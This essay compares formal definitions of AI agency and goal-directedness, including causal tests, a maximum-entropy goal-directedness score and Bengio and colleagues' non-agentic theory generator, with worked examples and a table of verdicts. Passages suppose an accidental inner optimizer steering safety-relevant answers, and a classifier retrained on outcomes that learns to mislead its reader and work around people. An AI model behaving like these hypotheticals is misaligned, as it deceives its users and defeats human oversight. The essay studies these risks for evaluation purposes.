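By this definition, the theory generator has some intelligence, few affordances and no goal. Its affordances depend on who reads its theories. A person with locked-in syndrome has no affordances, no matter how intelligent they are, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system confined to a computer can still affect the world through its operators. A generator whose theories go directly to a thousand automated laboratories has far more influence than an identical one with a single sceptical reader.

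The symmetry test is the most original part of the definition, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Its designers say that a classifier trained with log likelihood has no goal, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another has a preference. In the four-theory example, the equivalent is doubling the reward for A from 2 to 4, which makes the generator propose A 33% of the time instead of 20%.

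If the developers doubled A's prior because they sell a rival chemical and want people to blame A, that looks like a preference, but if they did it because earlier studies had found A harmful, it looks like ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Training produces the same network in both cases. Whether the symmetry is broken therefore depends on why the developers chose the number, which only their records can show. The designers partly recognized this in later work. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues assumed that the prior and the dataset serve only to establish what is true, and they left out of their safety argument the case in which someone engineers either one to steer the answers.

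The 2025 paper also holds that a goal needs a persistent state to keep track of it, which is one reason the inference machine is designed to forget each question. The paper's own chess example suggests that this requirement is too strong. A neural network that picks each move from the board alone stores nothing between moves, yet its weights favour winning every time, and the board records the plan's progress. Statelessness makes it harder to carry out a plan that leaves no traces in the input, but a generator that reads a growing scientific literature could find traces of its earlier proposals there.

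### Adapting when the consequences change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse that starts between two squares. The ice is slippery, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right reaches it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. The formal test has three stages:

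1. Separate each event from its mechanism, the rule that determines the event. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds for the cheese.
2. Change one mechanism, let the mouse learn about the change, and see whether its decision rule responds. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the mouse should switch to going left.
3. Cut the decision off from its effects and try again. If the ice sends the mouse to a random side whatever it does, moving the cheese should no longer alter its rule.

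If a rule responds in the second stage and stops responding in the third, it was adapting for the sake of its effects. The test also cuts each later event off from its effects, one at a time, to find out which events the mouse values for their own sake. The mouse responds to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so it values its position only as a means to the cheese.

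A frozen theory generator fails the test because nothing that happens in the world changes its probabilities. Most RL policies also fail it after training, and so does a thermostat, which would keep switching the same way if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the system together with the process that created it. Engineers who knew about the cooler would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

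Consider two theory generators together with their training. One is trained with prior times likelihood as its reward. For the other, the developers multiply each reward by the number of follow-up experiments the theory leads to, which is two for "both" and one for every other theory. Suppose readers then change their habits so that "neither" leads to two experiments and "both" to one, and the developers retrain both generators.

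| Generator | "Neither" before | "Neither" after | "Both" before | "Both" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior × likelihood | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Prior × likelihood × experiments | 7% | 18% | 57% | 36% |

Only the second theory generator adapts to what its theories cause, but an experiment generator adapts too. If the test of A stops working and the system's model of the world includes this fact, the expected information gain from that test falls to zero. After retraining, the generator proposes only the test of B.

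The test gives a different answer for the fixed-data generator if the score counts as part of the world. Changing the scoring rule changes the retrained generator, and if every theory received the same score, the generator would learn the same policy whatever that score was. The test then classifies the training process as an agent that values the score. It does the same for the training of almost any network, including the log-likelihood classifier. Kenton and colleagues prove their method correct on the assumption that agents maximize expected utility, and they warn that it may otherwise identify agents where there are none.

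Unlike other generators, those that read text can adapt while their weights are frozen. For example, the input might include a sentence saying that a laboratory will test the proposed theory, which signals a change in the consequences of the generator's proposals. If the proposals then shift although the evidence has not, the frozen network itself has passed the causal test.

### When someone relabels a classifier

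One objection to any such definition is that a chess-move classifier becomes a player when someone relabels its outputs, which suggests that the distinction between classifying and acting depends only on one's point of view.

The best reply is that a classifier and a player differ in what training selected their outputs for. Suppose a position allows three moves, with winning chances of 70%, 50% and 20%, which an accurate classifier reports. A contrary reader always plays the lowest-rated move and so wins 20% of the time. Retraining the classifier for accuracy leaves its ratings unchanged. Training it on whether the reader wins teaches it to give the best move the lowest rating, so the reader plays that move and wins 70% of the time. It has then become a player, because its outputs depend on what people will do with them as well as on the position. Such a system could also work around people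 who try to prevent an outcome, which is why this is the dangerous kind of selection.

The reply has limits. One line of code that always plays the top-rated move turns an accurate move classifier into a strong player. Adding such a line matters less for a theory generator, because always picking the most probable theory only produces a theory about, for example, what causes an illness. It would matter more if the theories were about which actions achieve some result.

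The training data may also carry selection for outcomes. If the classifier learned its ratings from the choices of a program trained to win, its own training rewarded only agreement with those choices, but the choices had been selected for winning. A theory generator trained to imitate persuasive scientists would have the same problem. The 2026 design is meant to avoid this by recording ordinary text as somebody's claim, which the system has to explain rather than continue.

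Training for accuracy might accidentally produce a network that pursues its own aim, which researchers call an inner optimizer. Bengio and colleagues answer that this cannot happen at the exact minimum of the training loss, because the Predictor then equals the posterior. Before training reaches that minimum, they argue that coordinated harmful errors are rare, whatever causes them. They remain somewhat worried that a network could give coherent explanations while steering the few answers that matter for safety. They also propose a behavioural sign of intention, which is that a system reliably produces an outcome that would almost never occur if the system were not aiming for it.

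### Goal-directedness as a number

A definition by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, makes that sign measurable. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, asks how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by assuming that it chooses at random:

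1. Pick the decisions and the utility.
2. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. In step-by-step problems these are the solutions of entropy-regularized RL, with a parameter β that runs from random choice at 0 to perfect optimization at infinity.
3. Find the member of this family that best predicts the system's actual choices, judged by the average log-probability it gives them.
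4. Subtract the average log-probability that random choice gives them.

The score is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right. If it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = log 2 and the score is 0.19. If it always heads for the cheese, the score is log 2, or 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

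For the GFlowNet, let the utility be log R plus the log P_B terms. By the equivalence with entropy-regularized RL, the generator is exactly the member of the family with β = 1, so assuming that it pursues this utility predicts its choices as well as anything could. That leaves only the comparison with random choice, meaning the untrained generator that picks evenly among the legal moves at each step. For each route, the log of the ratio between the GFlowNet's probability and the random one is the balance multiplier calculated earlier, which is −1.20 for stopping at once, 0.59 for B and 0.18 for each of the other three. The average of these values, weighted by the GFlowNet's probabilities, is 0.1 × (−1.20) + 0.3 × 0.59 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.165 nats. This is above zero because the generator prefers some routes to others and the utility predicts which ones. It would be zero only if the target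 probabilities matched random stepping.

If the utility is log R alone, a policy that always proposes "both" and picks the route at random has a goal-directedness score of log 3, or 1.10, while the GFlowNet scores about 0.1. If the utility also includes the log P_B terms, the policy that always proposes "both" scores only about 0.2, because each route to "both" then has utility log 2 and B alone has utility log 3. The policy that maximizes this utility always proposes B and scores log 6, or 1.79. A goal-directedness score therefore means little unless the utility is stated.

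The score also rises with the evidence. In the earlier case of a flat prior and eight independent datasets, an accurate sampler proposes "both" 91% of the time, and its score rises from 0.165 to 0.84. Its training and way of working haven't changed, but its choices are further from random because the data now favor one theory more strongly. An evaluator using a threshold of 0.5 would declare the generator goal-directed once scientists had collected enough data.

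MacDermott and colleagues warn against using their measure of goal-directedness this way. With a flexible enough class of utilities, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they consider it uninformative to score a language model against the text it writes. For example, a four-sided die weighted 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.11 when the utility of each side is the log of its probability. The GFlowNet gets the same score when one treats the finished theory as a single choice among four.

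It makes more sense to measure the score against something outside the generator. Suppose "both" leads readers to order two experiments, every other theory leads them to order one, and the utility is the number of experiments ordered. The family member that fits the posterior sampler best proposes "both" 40% of the time and each other theory 20%. Its score is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.25) + 0.6 × log(0.2/0.25) = 0.05. The generator whose rewards the developers multiplied by the number of experiments scores 0.23.

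The second number is larger, as it should be, but the sampler's is not zero, even though nothing in its training refers to experiments. This is because the evidence happens to favour the theory that leads to more of them. The score would still be positive if "neither" were the theory that led to two experiments. The sampler would then lead to fewer experiments than chance, but the measure counts systematic failure as a sign of aiming, just like systematic success. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for policies that do worse than random. They also suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from coincidental ones, which is what the causal test does.

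Two of their results help an evaluator. The score is zero for any utility the system's choices cannot affect. If the choices affect an event only through an intermediate outcome, the score towards the event cannot exceed the score towards that outcome. With the original rewards, the four-theory sampler scores at most 0.11 towards its own theories, so it can't score higher than that towards anything its readers do, provided the theory is its only influence on them. This limit rises as the posterior sharpens, so it is loosest when the generator is most confident.

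The published tests are small. In a grid of 40 squares, the score measured with respect to the environment's reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2 as the share of random moves rose from 10% to 50%. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of an optimal policy halved, from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the policy is aiming for the goal. The researchers note that the calculation may be intractable for large problems and requires running different policies in the environment.

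*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, citing conceptual and technical problems with this measure and with the search for goals inside a model. The measure's dependence on the chosen variables supports that conclusion if the aim is a single number for how goal-directed a system is. An evaluator usually has a narrower question, such as whether a generator favours theories that bring in orders for a company's products. Once the evaluator has fixed the decisions and the utility, the score has a definite value. Choosing which outcomes to check still takes judgement, and outcomes that nobody thought of will go unchecked.

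### Verdicts on four systems

The table applies these definitions to a theory generator trained on fixed data, the information-gain generator, a flow-trained game player, and a reward-maximizing agent such as a language model trained with RL to complete tasks with tools. The row for the causal definition takes training into account. The last row shows whether the system chooses outputs for their effects on the world beyond what someone asked for. The scores come from small worked cases. The information-gain generator chooses a test of A 52% of the time and a test of B 48% of the time. The game player chooses one move 75% of the time, and the maximizer always chooses it.

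| Standard | Theory generator on fixed data | Experiment generator | Flow-trained game player | Reward-maximizing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, preferences, choice | No: its score is a probability, with no separate preference | Roughly: it values informative tests but samples them | Roughly: it values winning but samples its moves | Yes: it seeks the highest expected reward |
| Three pillars | No: it favours no outcome in the world | Partly: it favours learning, but people run the tests | Yes, narrowly: it favours winning but can only make moves | Yes, if its tools and knowledge are broad |
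| Adapts to changed consequences | No for readers' reactions, yes for its own score | Yes: it drops a test that stops being informative | Yes: it learns new moves against a new opponent | Yes: it learns whatever now earns reward |
| Goal-directedness score | 0.17 towards its own score | 0.001 towards information gain | 0.13 towards winning | 0.69 towards winning |
| Worrying | No, if nothing in the reward or scaffold depends on readers | Somewhat: it picks tests for their predicted effects | Not in a board game, where those effects are the task | Yes, if its actions reach beyond the task |

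The scores do not rank the systems by how concerning they are. The experiment generator scores lowest because its two tests are almost equally informative. Adding a coin toss as a third option would raise its score to 0.41, even though it would never propose the toss and would run the two tests as often as before.

Readers who count a number in the computer's memory as part of the world will call the fixed-data generator an agent under the causal definition. That position is consistent, but it makes nearly all trained networks agents, so it gives no reason to treat this one with special care. Other readers will object to including training in the assessment, because users interact only with the frozen network. They would change most of the causal row to "no", including the answer for a reward maximizer, unless the frozen network can learn from its input that consequences have changed.

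The experiment generator is the hardest case. One can argue that it isn't an agent because its reward, information gain, stays the same if "A is harmful" and "A is harmless" are swapped, so it doesn't favor either answer. A critic can reply that it still favors running the test, and that tests can hurt people. The critic's argument is stronger when it comes to safeguards, because the generator chooses tests by their predicted effects. Someone should therefore screen the proposals for harm, even though the generator is trained to favor a much narrower set of effects than an agent trained on results.

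The "no" in the last row of the first column is based on what training selects for, so it applies to the network itself only for readers who accept that accidental goals are rare among accurate networks. Those who doubt this will want separate evidence about the network, such as checks on the datasets where a wrong theory would do the most damage.
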